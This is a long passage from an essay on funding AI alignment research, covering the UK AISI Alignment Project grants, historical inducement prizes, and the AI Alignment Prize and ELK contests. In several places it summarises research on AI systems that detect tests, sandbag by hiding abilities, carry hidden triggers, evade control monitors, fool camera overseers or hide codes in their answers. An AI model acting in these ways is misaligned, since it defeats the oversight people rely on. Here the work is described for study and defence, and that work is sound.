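Unlike most of the expert funds, AISI told applicants in advance how it would judge them. Its *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* sets out five criteria. A proposal had to be relevant to alignment, feasible, innovative and "actionable", meaning it would produce something developers or regulators could use, and the team had to seem able to carry it out. An application had to meet all five to be funded.

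Applicants first sent a short expression of interest, with up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on the timetable and 200 on the budget, plus up to five earlier pieces of work. By the deadline of 10 September 2025, AISI had received more than 800 from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Its timetable allowed a week to read them, almost a million words if every applicant had used the full allowance. AISI's own alignment researchers read them and shortlisted 101 proposals, about one in eight.

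Each shortlisted applicant then worked for three or four weeks with one of these researchers, whom AISI calls a Research Sponsor, on the plan, methods and budget. The sponsors did not sit on the panel that assessed the finished proposals. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) explains that this was to avoid "advocacy bias", since a sponsor who has spent weeks improving a proposal will want it to win. Outside experts reviewed the full applications and a board made the final choice. The arrangement is sensible, though the same team still chose the 101 proposals that went to the panel.

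AISI funded 60 projects in eight countries, about one in 13 applications. It had planned to tell applicants the result between 5 and 19 November 2025. On 27 November its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, was still looking for money. He wrote that about 100 applications were very promising and that the fund was £13 million to £17 million short (Irving, 2025). AISI raised £12 million more, nearly half of it from OpenAI, and announced the awards on 19 February 2026, more than five months after the application deadline. The Survival and Flourishing Fund took about as long over its 2026 main round. Fundraising probably caused much of AISI's delay, and a fund that had its money at the start could have answered sooner. AISI nearly covered the shortfall but still turned down 41 shortlisted projects, so the reviewers probably rejected some of them on their merits.

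The average grant was about £450,000, more than ten times the Long-Term Future Fund's average and enough to pay for a team. For example, ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *ELLIS Institute PIs supported by UK government to research AI safety* (2026) describes a two-year grant that employs five researchers full-time.

### What the grants pay for

The Tübingen team studies whether AI models can tell when someone is testing them. A model that can tell might behave well in the test and differently afterwards, which would undermine most safety evaluations. Other projects are further from current practice. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* gives three examples to show the range.

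LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system called Scientist AI. One part of the system proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and they communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, to reduce the risk that it deceives its users or pursues its own aims.

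The Stanford physicists Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli work on optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's internal numbers during training. Current optimisers produce strong models, but nobody can predict which of many possible solutions they will reach. Silverstein's method makes the outcomes follow a known probability distribution, and the project will test at larger scale whether this helps steer training towards safer models.

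The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT apply mechanism design, the study of rules that lead self-interested parties who know things the designer doesn't to act as the designer wants. Auctions are the standard example.

Some grants are smaller. Amii (2026), an AI institute in Alberta, reported that two of its researchers would each receive $165,000 for one year, with a possible second year, through a Canadian partner. One of them, Bei Jiang, is adapting statistical tools for rare events to estimate how often a language model fails in ways that ordinary testing misses.

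### The first results

Two papers from September 2026 credit the project. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) considers an AI system whose abilities and aims are both unknown. It starts from the idea that a capable system can appear weak by deliberately doing badly on tests, which researchers call sandbagging, but a weak system cannot fake abilities it lacks.

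In the model, a person wants the AI's action *a* to match the true situation θ, and loses (*a* − θ)² when it doesn't. The AI has a bias *b* and aims for θ + *b*. If the right action is 10 and the bias is 2, the AI prefers 12, and the person loses 4 if it takes that action. The person tests the AI and then decides which actions to permit.

If more capable systems are less biased, testing works as well as knowing the AI's abilities and bias in advance. A capable AI gains by showing what it can do, because the person will then give it more freedom. If more capable systems are more biased, the person would want to restrict them, so a capable AI does better by hiding its abilities. Testing is then useless, and the person's best option is to set the same limits for every system. The result shows when capability tests can be a safe basis for granting permissions, which is how AI companies now use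 them. But it is a theorem about a deliberately simple model, and the paper, which the economists mark as preliminary, has no experiments on real systems.

The second paper, *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026), is experimental and its findings are mostly negative. It examines a method in which developers train a model on many documents about how it should behave, before the later training that teaches it to do tasks. Developers hope the model will absorb the principles and apply them in situations where it has seen no demonstrations.

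The team created a task in which a model assigns ships to trade routes, and trained one version on documents about a charter that promotes fairness and another on documents about maximising profit. Both then saw 8,192 worked examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the team later tested cases where the two conflicted, the charter model followed the charter 90% of the time. The team then repeated the exercise with 164 of the examples (2%) changed to favour profit. The charter model now followed the charter 13% of the time, although it had been trained on 190 million tokens (word fragments) of midtraining data. It still endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before, so asking it about its values would not have revealed the change.

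The method also did little for the two of the charter's seven rules that the later examples left out. On those two, midtraining raised one model's compliance from 19% to 53% and another's from 26% to 37%. Baines and colleagues warn that their procedure may differ from the companies' because the companies publish too little for anyone to copy theirs exactly. Funders should still want results like this, because it gives precise conditions under which a popular method fails, and other researchers can test them.

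It is too early to judge the quality of the programme. Projects last six months to two years, and most are less than a year old. The 60 projects have produced two papers, which shows only that some grantees work fast. Grantees must send AISI a final report, which its staff will check against the promised outcomes, but AISI has not committed to publishing these reports. The 41 applicants who reached the last stage but were not funded would make a good comparison group if AISI followed them up.

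How much the funding changed what researchers would have done anyway probably also varies a great deal. *Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training* (2026), a paper behind the Stanford project, appeared in January, before the awards, and acknowledges support from the Simons Foundation's programmes. Silverstein's research was already under way, so the grant adds a larger test and a turn towards safety. The funding seems to have made more difference for the economists. They are prominent in a field with little tradition of alignment research, and an ordinary economics funder might not have paid them to work on it.

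### Who chooses, and what the companies get

Companies provided a large share of the £27 million. OpenAI's £5.6 million is about a fifth of it, and OpenAI and AWS together may account for almost two fifths if the total includes the AWS credits. Anthropic contributed computing, according to Transformer, and Microsoft also gave support, but the government's announcements don't include a figure for either contribution.

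UK AISI's staff, reviewers and board chose the grantees, but Anthropic and AWS, as founding partners, could also have had a say. AISI told applicants that each funder in the coalition "may review and score applications according to their own criteria", and that final decisions would follow from the reviews. In its account of how it chose the 60 projects, AISI doesn't mention whether any company reviewed applications.

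OpenAI has been more explicit, writing in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money did not influence the selection process and only increased the number of vetted projects that could be funded. The dates support this, since Irving had his list of promising applications in November and OpenAI announced its grant in February. OpenAI's money would pay for about 12 projects at the average grant size.

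Companies could also influence the fund through its advisers, who guide its "direction and research focus", according to UK AISI. One of the seven, Zico Kolter, sits on OpenAI's board, and another, Sydney Levine, works at Google DeepMind. The advisers also include critics of the industry, such as Bengio and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research. Bengio's presence raises a different problem, because his organisation, LawZero, won a grant. LawZero's website also has a profile of Geoffrey Irving that lists only his post at AISI. AISI promised to take conflicts of interest into account from the first stage, and nothing suggests that Bengio judged LawZero's application. But AISI could have removed the doubt by publishing who stepped aside from which decisions.

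The best reason to take the companies' money is that it paid for research they were unlikely to do themselves. OpenAI argues that labs have the advantage in work that needs frontier models and enormous computing power, while outsiders are better placed to try theoretical and unconventional ideas. Irving, who worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before AISI, came to a similar view. When he announced his departure in 2026, he wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that the companies' safety efforts fall within a narrow range of strategies, partly because of groupthink, and that it is not clear those strategies will work.

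The results so far also count in favour. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* reported encouraging results from training on documents of this kind. Four months later, grantees on a project that Anthropic had helped to fund published evidence against relying on such training. One paper cannot show that nobody held back, but it shows that a grantee could publish an unwelcome finding.

Critics can point to what the companies gain. The government titled its February announcement *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, so for £5.6 million OpenAI received a public endorsement of its commitment to safety. The government also presents alignment as a way to speed up the adoption of AI, and a fund with that purpose is unlikely to support research on whether companies should build such systems at all. OpenAI also benefits from the division of labour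 it describes, because outsiders who work on theory are not examining its products. In this round, though, the emphasis on theory came from AISI, which published its research agenda six months before OpenAI joined.

AISI also tests the companies' models and relies on the companies for early access, which makes the problem more serious than it would be for a charity. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that ministers created AISI without legislation and that members of Parliament have questioned its independence. An official who hopes that OpenAI will contribute to the next round has a small reason to avoid a quarrel over a test result. No evidence suggests that any official has done so.

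On balance, AISI was right to accept OpenAI's money, because it arrived after the screening and paid for projects that might otherwise have gone unfunded. The rule that lets funders score applications is harder to defend. AISI could keep the contributions but stop letting companies score applications, or it could publish the scores.

### Who could apply, and the missing second round

The terms favoured people with an employer, although UK AISI invited applications from "everyone". The lead applicant needed an employment contract with a university, nonprofit or company for the length of the grant, so most PhD students could not lead a project. AISI said it would usually pair independent researchers with a host organisation that could receive the money. It also warned career changers that approval was less likely without evidence of successful work in the field, and it did not pay for training.

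The payment terms limit who can take part as much as the eligibility rules do. AISI chooses projects before the work, as in push funding, but pays monthly in arrears once grantees have reported on their milestones. In exceptional cases, it can make one payment in advance. Someone living on savings may not be able to wait a month for payment, as a university easily can. Together with the £50,000 minimum, these terms exclude nearly everyone the Long-Term Future Fund used to support. This is a reasonable choice for a government that has to account for public money, but an open call of this sort cannot replace small grants to individuals.

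Rejected applicants received no individual feedback, though they could revise their proposals and try again. In February 2026 the government promised a second round that summer. By August UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* said, without giving a reason, that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", although AISI expected to offer other academic grants. By then several of the people behind the project had left, including Irving, Jacob Pfau and Alex Holness-Tofts of AISI's alignment team, who were among the founders of the nonprofit Resolution. One reason they gave for staying outside the AI companies was that if they find only obstacles to alignment, "it is easier to be loud from the outside".

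The departures may explain the missing round, and they also affect how independent later judgements of the grants can be. David Africa, who helped write the project's research agenda, is now at Resolution and co-wrote the midtraining paper. Close contact between funder and grantee is part of the design and may well improve the research, but it makes people from that team poor judges of whether the programme worked.

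## Inducement prizes outside AI: farm machinery, cars and what the studies found

The expert funds and the Alignment Project choose people before seeing what they produce, whereas the sponsor of an inducement prize sets a goal and pays whoever reaches it. Economists expect a prize to beat a grant when nobody can predict the winner, the sponsor can state the goal exactly, and solutions are easy to check. If one group is clearly best placed to succeed, the sponsor may as well give it a grant. *How effective are prizes at spurring innovation*, a review on the EA Forum, adds cases of moral hazard, in which a grantee could slacken after being paid without the funder knowing.

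A prize can also draw attention to work that the market undervalues. MIT News gives the example of clean cars, where inventors earn little by reducing carbon emissions because those emissions carry no real price. Much independent alignment research has the same problem, since someone who finds a flaw in a training method usually has nothing to sell.

The sponsor also has to choose between a fixed deadline and a fixed goal. In 2005 DARPA, the American military research agency, set a date for a race between driverless vehicles. A deadline allows a vaguer goal, but there may be no good entries. A fixed goal, as in the Clay Institute's prizes for famous mathematical problems, can motivate people for decades but needs exact wording. In 1714 the British government offered £20,000 for a way of measuring longitude at sea. John Harrison solved the problem in the 1750s, but he quarrelled with the authorities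 over the conditions and had to wait until 1773 for part of the money.

### How large a prize has to be

Suppose the work costs an entrant $25,000 and the chance of winning is one in five. A risk-neutral entrant, who cares only about the average outcome, will enter only if the prize is at least $125,000, since a fifth of that is $25,000. If five such people enter, they spend $125,000 between them. The sponsor pays the same as it would for five $25,000 grants, but it doesn't have to pick the five people and pays nothing if they all fail.

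Few individuals are risk-neutral about sums like these. Suppose an entrant has $50,000 in savings and values every doubling of them equally, a common assumption in economics. Entering costs $25,000, half the savings, and the chance of losing is four in five. For entering to be worthwhile, a win has to double the savings four times, to $800,000. The entrant has $25,000 left after paying for the work, so the prize has to be $775,000, about six times the $125,000 that would be enough for a risk-neutral entrant. A university or a company could afford to enter for a prize of little more than $125,000. Prizes therefore favour entrants who already have money, unless the sponsor also gives small grants towards entrants' costs.

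Entrants often want more than the prize money. Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas (2011), in *Inducement Prizes and Innovation*, point out that 26 teams spent over $100 million competing for the $10 million X Prize for suborbital spaceflight. The teams spent about $4 million each on average, but if they all had an equal chance of winning, each could expect a reward of only about $385,000. Either the teams badly overrated their chances or they also wanted publicity, customers and the achievement itself.

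### A century of farm machinery

The Royal Agricultural Society of England began offering prizes for farm machines at its annual show in 1839. After the first few shows, it published a list a year ahead of the kinds of machine it wanted and what it would pay. Brunt and colleagues collected the records up to 1939, which cover 15,032 entries and 1,986 awards.

The society's judges tried out reapers on a working farm at harvest time, and its engineer invented an instrument to measure how hard a horse had to pull each plough. The judges withheld awards when no machine was good enough. In 1877 no machine for binding sheaves earned the gold medal on offer, so the society kept the competition open and gave the medal the next year to an improved machine from the American firm McCormick.

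The prize money was small, about a third of the price of a single winning machine. Testing cost far more, even though engineers could measure the goals. By 1878 the trials cost about £2,000 a year, while cash awards over the whole century averaged less than £150 a show in 1871 prices. The expense of the trials was a major reason the society later held fewer competitions.

To find out whether the prizes worked, Brunt and colleagues sorted the machines into 12 categories and checked whether more people entered a category when the society had announced more prizes for it. They did the same with patents, using a database of over 900,000 British grants. To measure quality, they also separately counted the patents whose owners paid a £50 fee to keep them in force beyond the third year.

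The society may have offered prizes in fields that were already booming, which could make the prizes look more effective than they were. To address this, Brunt and colleagues used the years from 1856 to 1872, when the society rotated the prizes among three groups of machines on a fixed three-year cycle. Invention is unlikely to have followed the same cycle by chance, so these years give the best evidence.

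| Change in the prizes announced | Effect, 1839–1939 | Effect, 1856–1872 |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the prize money | 7% more entries | 12% more entries |
| One more gold medal | 53% more entries | 144% more entries |
| Twice the prize money | no clear effect on patents | under 1% more patents |
| One more medal of any kind | no clear effect on patents | 8% more patents |
| One more gold medal | no clear effect on patents | 16% more patents |
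| One more gold medal | not measured for renewed patents | 23% more renewed patents |

Brunt and colleagues conclude that medals worked better than money, because winners could advertise the society's approval to buyers. But the society announced fewer than one medal per contest on average, so an extra medal was a bigger change than a doubling of the money. It also tended to offer cash and gold medals together. Once the analysis allows for the cash, the effect of gold medals on entries shrinks and is no longer statistically significant. A 12% effect on patents in the rotation years remains, but the society announced only 16 gold medals in the century, so the estimates for the 17 rotation years rest on very few medals.

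The finding about the number of cash prizes is more robust. Doubling the number while holding the average value constant attracted 23% more entries over the century, while raising the average value attracted slightly fewer. Most entrants seem to have cared more about winning a prize than about its size. A sponsor with $100,000 might therefore do better with ten prizes than with one, at least where winning helps people sell something or find a job.

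Prizes can also pull inventors away from other useful work. Brunt and colleagues followed people who entered or patented repeatedly and found no sign that a prize made them more likely to switch categories. Patents also rose among inventors who never entered the competitions, perhaps because they learned from the prize list which machines farmers needed. In their 2011 paper, Brunt and colleagues wrote that redirected effort could not explain the boost to innovation, but the abstract of the published version, *Inducement prizes and innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2012), attributes part of the boost to redirection. Inventors may also have held back machines until their category's turn, or patented more because they were about to show their designs in public. The prizes probably produced some extra invention, but the figures in the table are better read as upper estimates.

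*Prestige and Profit*, a later study of a different society, is less encouraging. It matched several thousand prizes offered by the Royal Society of Arts between 1750 and 1850 with patent records and the applicants' biographies. Inventors whose work was commercially valuable typically patented it and ignored the prizes. The Royal Society of Arts at first refused prizes to patented inventions, while the agricultural society let inventors have both, which may account for much of the difference between the two studies' findings. Alignment researchers seldom have to choose between a prize and a patent, but those with good ideas may have to choose between entering a contest and taking a job at an AI company.

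### The car prize

The Progressive Insurance Automotive X Prize set a harder goal than the farm trials, which compared existing types of machine. It offered $10 million for clean cars that exceeded the equivalent of 100 miles per gallon and that a manufacturer could produce on a commercial scale. Three small teams shared the money in 2010, with half going to Edison2, a Virginia company.

*Grand Innovation Prizes* (Murray, Stern and colleagues, 2012) used the contest to compare the theory of prizes with how the organisers wrote the specifications and governed the award, what motivated entrants, and who qualified. Practice differed from theory in three respects. Specifying the goal was much more complicated than theorists assume. Entrants responded to incentives other than the cash and did not treat patents as the theory predicts. Running the contest fairly was a large task that theorists had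 mostly overlooked. *Governing Innovation Prizes* (2014) examined the problems of governing the same contest.

The stated goal made the specifications difficult to write. "Miles per gallon" has no direct meaning for an electric car, so the organisers needed a conversion. A prototype's fitness for commercial production is harder to measure than its fuel use, so someone has to judge the entrant's plans. Each rule also shapes the cars people build. A close study of one contest cannot show whether cleaner cars would have arrived as soon without it.

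### Duplication, secrecy and bad targets

Grants can support five people working on different parts of a problem. A prize gives all five a reason to attempt the same thing and to hide their progress, so each may repeat the others' mistakes. The agricultural society reduced this duplication by putting the machines on public display after the judging and letting inventors inspect the products of larger manufacturers. In *AI safety prizes*, a post from July 2026, Oscar Delaney suggests smaller prizes along the way for partial results, or even for promising failures, if the winners share what they learned.

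A badly chosen target can do more damage than duplicated work, because entrants will meet the wording of a goal even when they can see that the sponsor meant something else. Delaney also worries that a large prize could draw people away from more important research. A sponsor can avoid exact wording by letting experts judge, but that takes the experts' time and encourages entrants to guess what the judges like. Max Harms had this problem with grant applicants who repeated his own theory back to him.

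### Which AI safety problems suit a prize

Delaney's strongest candidate is technology for checking how people use computing power. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has argued for refitting data centres so that they can run AI models but not train them. A sponsor could pay for a working prototype that met set limits on cost and quality, or promise in advance to buy a certain number of the devices, which economists call an advance market commitment. The research group Rethink Priorities reviewed the pilot of this idea for pneumococcal vaccines. It saw a lot of potential in the idea, but also had to answer criticisms that the pilot had not sped up research and had cost too much. The think tank IFP also recommends prizes for AI verification, paid for by philanthropists.

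AI control aims to prevent harm from AI systems even if their goals are bad. Entrants in a prize contest might build a supervisor from a weak model and try to catch the malicious actions of a stronger model that researchers had deliberately made untrustworthy. The sponsor could set a minimum detection rate and a limit on computing, and a program could score the entries. But a supervisor that catches one such model may miss another that behaves differently, so the organisers would have to test entries on models the entrants had never seen.

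Answers to some interpretability problems are also easy to check. The trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel offered $50,000 for finding the hidden trigger in a model they had tampered with. They knew the answer, so they could easily check entries. Delaney warns that the field changes direction quickly, and a prize for a particular technique could look pointless a year later.

Delaney doubts that anyone can specify what a solution to alignment, or even to a narrow part of it, would look like. A sponsor could offer billions of dollars for "solving alignment" and pay only when a varied panel of researchers agreed that someone had done it. But Delaney expects progress to come in many small steps, so he doubts that a single final prize is the best approach. Annual awards for the best papers would reward those steps, and sponsors could restrict them to people outside the AI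 companies, for whom the cash matters more. The judging would still be subjective and slow, and a prize makes no difference if the author would have written the paper anyway. He thinks policy research is a poor fit for prizes because recognising a good policy idea can be harder than having one.

### Would prizes suit the new donors?

Delaney thinks prizes may particularly suit people who have recently become rich from AI. They can keep the money invested and pay later, which he says could easily more than double what it buys if their investments grow quickly. By then AI systems may also be able to do much of the judging. Independent judges applying published criteria would also put some distance between AI company employees and the researchers who receive their money.

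One commenter on the post objected to the argument about investments. Suppose everyone can double their money in a year. The donor can turn $125,000 into $250,000 by waiting, but an entrant who would have accepted $125,000 today will want $250,000 in a year, so the donor gains nothing. Waiting helps the donor only if they expect better returns than the entrants do. A donor with shares in an AI company may well expect that, but a researcher living on savings may need the money too soon for even a doubled prize to make up for the wait. Entrants also have to trust that the sponsor will still be solvent, which is why Delaney wants a reputable body with little risk of bankruptcy to hold the funds.

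His point about independence is stronger, because a donor who has set the criteria in advance cannot quietly turn down a critic. But the donor still chooses the question and could fund work on every problem except the ones that embarrass the company.

In the comments on the EA Forum copy of *AI safety prizes*, a reader named Austin argued that supporters of prizes underestimate the work of finding entrants, which includes approaching people, making entry easy and giving quick feedback. He thought a large pot mattered less. He rated the book review contest on Scott Alexander's blog highly for finding good writers, and thought Coefficient Giving's much better paid contests had produced less. He also liked the idea of a "Nobel prize" for AI safety with prestige as the main reward. Chris Leong replied that money can help a new prize become prestigious. The farm records fit both views. Entrants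 cared more about winning something than about the amount, but the society that gave the medals already had a royal charter and a large audience.

Another commenter proposed paying for whatever had made things go well, without setting a goal beforehand. Ten successive juries would each look back at the same year and award $10 million to whoever had done most to improve things that year. Covering ten years would take 100 awards and $1 billion, and the last jury would sit in year 20. Later juries would know more about what had mattered, but researchers could not plan around such a distant and uncertain payment. The commenter accepted that the scheme would depend almost entirely on who sat on the juries.

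### A prize for inspecting AI labs

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's prize for inspections between rival AI labs has no deadline. To qualify, inspections must look for dangers before a model's release, such as theft of the model or its escape from an isolated test environment. According to Manifund, Jaan Tallinn will give at least $5 million, plus one dollar for every two from other funders, up to another $5 million. The total would reach its $20 million maximum if others gave $10 million. There is no formal application, but would-be inspectors can ask the fund to check their eligibility in advance.

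Yang (2026) reported for the Chinese technology site DoNews that each inspection needs three parties. An independent, non-governmental body with experience of auditing AI starts the inspection and is mainly responsible for it. It hires a rival lab as a contractor to supply extra experts, computing and AI models. The lab under inspection has to agree to take part. If two labs inspect each other, each of the two inspections needs its own set of these roles.

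The prize meets some of the economists' conditions. The sponsor can describe the arrangement it wants and easily confirm that an inspection took place. Confirming that the inspection was any good is much harder, and a supervisor could satisfy the three roles with a polite visit that finds nothing. The labs might also prefer such a visit, since a rival's staff would be looking at their security.

A team building a car can improve its chances by building a better car, but an inspector who prepares well can still fail to win this prize because a lab refuses inspection. The fund may give grants to would-be inspectors, which would reduce their risk but give the labs no new reason to agree.

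## Contests for alignment ideas: the AI Alignment Prize and the ELK prize

Few alignment problems come with a stated goal that judges can test entries against, the way they can test a plough or a car. Sponsors of contests for ideas therefore leave the goal open and let experts pick the entries they like best. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, funded the AI Alignment Prize in 2017, and the research centre he later founded ran the much larger ELK prize in 2022. The sponsors wanted both good ideas and new people in a small field, and a contest can do well on one of these and badly on the other.

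### Four rounds of the AI Alignment Prize

Zvi Mowshowitz and Vladimir Slepnev organised the AI Alignment Prize, and Christiano made the final decisions. The first call for entries, *Announcing the AI Alignment Prize* (Mowshowitz and Slepnev, 2017), offered $5,000 for new ideas about aligning AI more capable than people. Entrants could submit a blog post or paper of any length, and the judging would be subjective. The organisers received more than 40 entries and tripled the prize money.

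| Round | Open | Entries | Minimum promised | Paid | Paid per entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nov–Dec 2017 | 40 | $5,000 | $15,000 | $375 |
| 2 | Jan–Apr 2018 | 37 | $10,000 | $15,000 | $405 |
| 3 | Apr–Jun 2018 | 12 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $833 |
| 4 | Jul–Dec 2018 | 10 | $10,000 | $20,000 | $2,000 |

The payments add up to $60,000, although LessWrong's *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize* gives a total of $50,000. The entry counts are not quite comparable because the organisers counted people in round 3 and allowed each person only one entry in round 4.

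Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) won the first round of the AI Alignment Prize with *Goodhart Taxonomy*, a post that classifies the ways Goodhart's law operates. In one, a measure correlates with the goal but doesn't cause it. For example, basketball skill correlates with height, but practising basketball won't make anyone taller. Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano also gave $2,000 each to five others, two of whom had no affiliation (*Announcement*, 2018). They said they weren't fans of one winner's overall proposal and were paying for the philosophy around it.

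In the second round, Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) gave the first prize to Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter for a 67-page paper on how agents that learn from rewards can end up with the wrong aims. Vanessa Kosoy, also of MIRI, won the third round with an essay on her research programme, the learning-theoretic agenda, which aims to prove mathematical guarantees about how learning systems will behave. Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) thought the essay much more accessible than earlier writing on the subject. Alexander Turner came second with two posts on stopping an AI from causing side effects, such as breaking a vase on its way across a room.

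Turner also won one of the two first prizes in the fourth round, for a method that penalises an AI for changing its own ability to pursue other goals. The other went to Garrabrant and Abram Demski for *Embedded Agency*, a series on agents that are part of the world they reason about. Ryan Carey and Wei Dai won smaller prizes.

Much of this work lasted. Within three months of the first result, Garrabrant and another researcher had turned the Goodhart post into a formal paper. Everitt and Carey later co-wrote *Human Control: Definitions and Algorithms*, on what an AI and its overseer must each do for shutdown to be a real safeguard. Kosoy is still pursuing her agenda, and Petillo introduces her in *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy* as an independent researcher supported by MIRI.

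However, Garrabrant, Kosoy and Turner won $38,000 of the $60,000, counting the prize that Garrabrant shared with Demski. Garrabrant and Kosoy worked on alignment at MIRI before the contest began.

### Why the entries dried up

Mowshowitz and Slepnev closed the AI Alignment Prize in January 2019 because participation had fallen with each round (*Announcement*). Slepnev, who had suggested closing it, blamed small prizes and low prestige. He wrote that nobody would do good safety work just for a chance at $5,000. He thought prestige was a stronger incentive than money, but it fell as entries fell, which put off more people. He guessed that offering ten times as much would mostly attract bad entries. He also didn't enjoy running a project that wasn't growing.

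Entries did not recover, although the average payment per entry had more than doubled by round 3 and round 4 stayed open more than twice as long. One reader objected that the decline should have stopped by itself, since fewer entries give each entrant a better chance. But the pay was still poor for the work required. The average entrant in round 3 got $833, and one of the people who ran the LessWrong forum, where most of the discussion took place, said he would have needed about a month of work to produce anything that might win.

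Some entrants described being discouraged. One thought about 30 people had entered the first round and then given up when they saw how polished the winning entries were. Another had stopped thinking about the prize because the winners were mostly established people "who would have done their work anyway".

A reader had raised that complaint in the second round, asking why the organisers were rewarding a 67-page paper that was already under way. The reply evidently came from Christiano, since its writer spoke of the money as his own. He wanted people doing good alignment work always to have plenty of money. Paying only for work that the prize had caused would save him some money, he argued, but every winner would have to make it look as if the prize had made the difference.

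That is a good argument for a prize that people expect to last. Another reader similarly thought it might take more than a year of prizes before promising researchers noticed a steady source of money and built up the skill to win it, so sponsors should promise in advance to keep awarding prizes for some time. Christiano's prize ran for 14 months, and the organisers announced one round at a time. Christiano paid for a good deal of work that would have happened anyway, and the prize ended before anyone could plan around it.

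Even so, the prize prompted some work. Kosoy wrote that without it she would probably not have written her winning essay, or would have written it much later. She was usually reluctant to publish anything without theorems, and the contest seemed a suitable place for an essay. Garrabrant had left the Goodhart post about 20% written for months. He said he would probably not have finished it without the prize, and that finishing it got him writing in public. An amateur began working on alignment after reading about the first results. He guessed that he was motivated by the message that serious researchers wanted ideas from people like him.

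In Garrabrant's and Kosoy's cases the research mostly existed, and the contest gave them a reason to write it up. Getting it written up is worth a few thousand dollars, since other people can't build on research they haven't seen. Turner's account of his third-round win is similar. He had the core idea within an hour of first thinking about the problem, and developed it for five to ten hours a week while doing coursework and research on designing molecules. He had originally written it up for an application to the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley. By the time he won again, he was a former CHAI intern (CHAI, 2019), so other people had already noticed him.

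Mowshowitz promised to write up the lessons within a month. Readers reminded him several times, and one later looked through his posts and couldn't find the write-up. This is a pity, because the organisers knew who had entered and could have asked people who stopped entering why they did.

### The ELK prize

In January 2022 Christiano's new organisation, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), offered prizes for ideas on one problem, eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). A proposal could win up to $50,000, ten times the minimum first prize in most rounds of the earlier contest.

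Holden Karnofsky, who sat on ARC's board, explained the problem in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*. An AI operates the controls of a vault to protect a diamond from thieves, and its owners watch through a camera. The AI can predict what the camera will show after any series of actions. Some of those actions might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera while leaving the picture looking fine. To predict that picture correctly, the AI must contain information about the tampering. ARC wanted a way to train a second component, the reporter, to read out that information and answer questions honestly.

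The difficulty is that people can only check the reporter's training answers in cases they understand. In those cases, a reporter that translates what the predictor has represented will score perfectly, but so will one that works out what a human watching the camera would believe. The two give different answers only when the human has been fooled, and nobody has reliable answers to train on for those cases. If imitating the human is simpler, training will tend to produce a reporter that does so.

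ARC treated the search for a solution as a game between a builder, who proposes a training method, and a breaker, who describes a possible situation in which that method would still produce the imitator. According to ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, an entry would win $5,000 if it survived every counterexample on the published list, forcing the breaker to find a new one, even if it didn't solve the problem. ARC reserved the $50,000 for a proposal that it had not considered and that looked sufficiently promising or took a new idea to break.

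One popular line of attack shows how the rule worked in practice:

1. Entrants proposed training the reporter to be useful to another AI. That AI would see the reporter's answers and try to guess the predictor's internal state. An honest reporter ought to be more helpful than one that only repeats what a human would think.
2. ARC's counterexample was a reporter that hides a code in its choice of words. It could pass on plenty of information while still giving false answers. ARC thought such a channel was essentially always available, so proposals that failed here got an honourable mention worth $1,000.
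3. Some entrants blocked the code by stripping the answers down to a few fixed options and checking them against each other for consistency.
4. ARC then had to imagine a code hidden in facts that no other answer constrains, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. It counted this as a further pessimistic assumption about the world, so these proposals won prizes.

ARC received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions, for a total of $274,000, more than four times what the AI Alignment Prize paid in four rounds. Slepnev's guess about larger sums was too pessimistic, because the number and quality of the entries surprised ARC. But besides more prize money, ELK entrants had a defined problem, worked examples to copy and an offer of quick feedback on rough outlines, and the field had grown since 2018.

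The timing of entries also mattered. In the earlier prize, one reader had warned that people could gain by waiting to see what others posted. ARC's contest favoured early entries instead, because once ARC had published a new counterexample, later entries had to survive that one too. According to ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, the first 30 proposals earned $70,000 in total, or about $2,300 each, while the other 167 earned $204,000, or about $1,200 each. The difference may be because the keenest entrants came first, and ARC acknowledged that its standards differed slightly between the two halves of the contest.

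Although prizes usually give people a reason to hide ideas from rivals, David Dalrymple shared his prize money with another entrant, Scott Viteri. ARC had given Dalrymple $5,000 for an idea that predated the contest. He estimated that he would have been half as likely to think of it without an earlier comment by Viteri. He divided the credit by the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that averages what each person adds over every order in which they could have joined. Viteri adds nothing if he comes first and raises the chance of the idea from a half to one if he comes second. The average is a quarter, so Dalrymple asked ARC to send Viteri 25% of the prize.

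No entry won the $50,000 prize. ARC said that several contained tricks or counterexamples it hadn't seen, but that most explored approaches it had already considered. It had underestimated how often people working separately would arrive at the same ideas. Mark Xu, who with Christiano made up ARC's entire research staff when the contest began, wrote afterwards that nine months of work had mostly ruled out solving the problem with a simple trick. He put the chance of solving the whole problem at perhaps one in three.

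The judging was also rough. ARC apologised for "fuzzy judgment calls" and said it had no time to correct mistakes. One entrant argued in the comments that no known counterexample defeated his fifth proposal. ARC's representative first misremembered it, then spent several exchanges discussing another of the entrant's proposals, before agreeing that the fifth was more promising than those that hidden codes could defeat. The representative then sketched a new counterexample without working it out in full. The entrant had won money anyway, and could press his case because he understood ARC's game well. A less confident newcomer with an equally good idea would have received the verdict without any such discussion.

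### AI Alignment Awards

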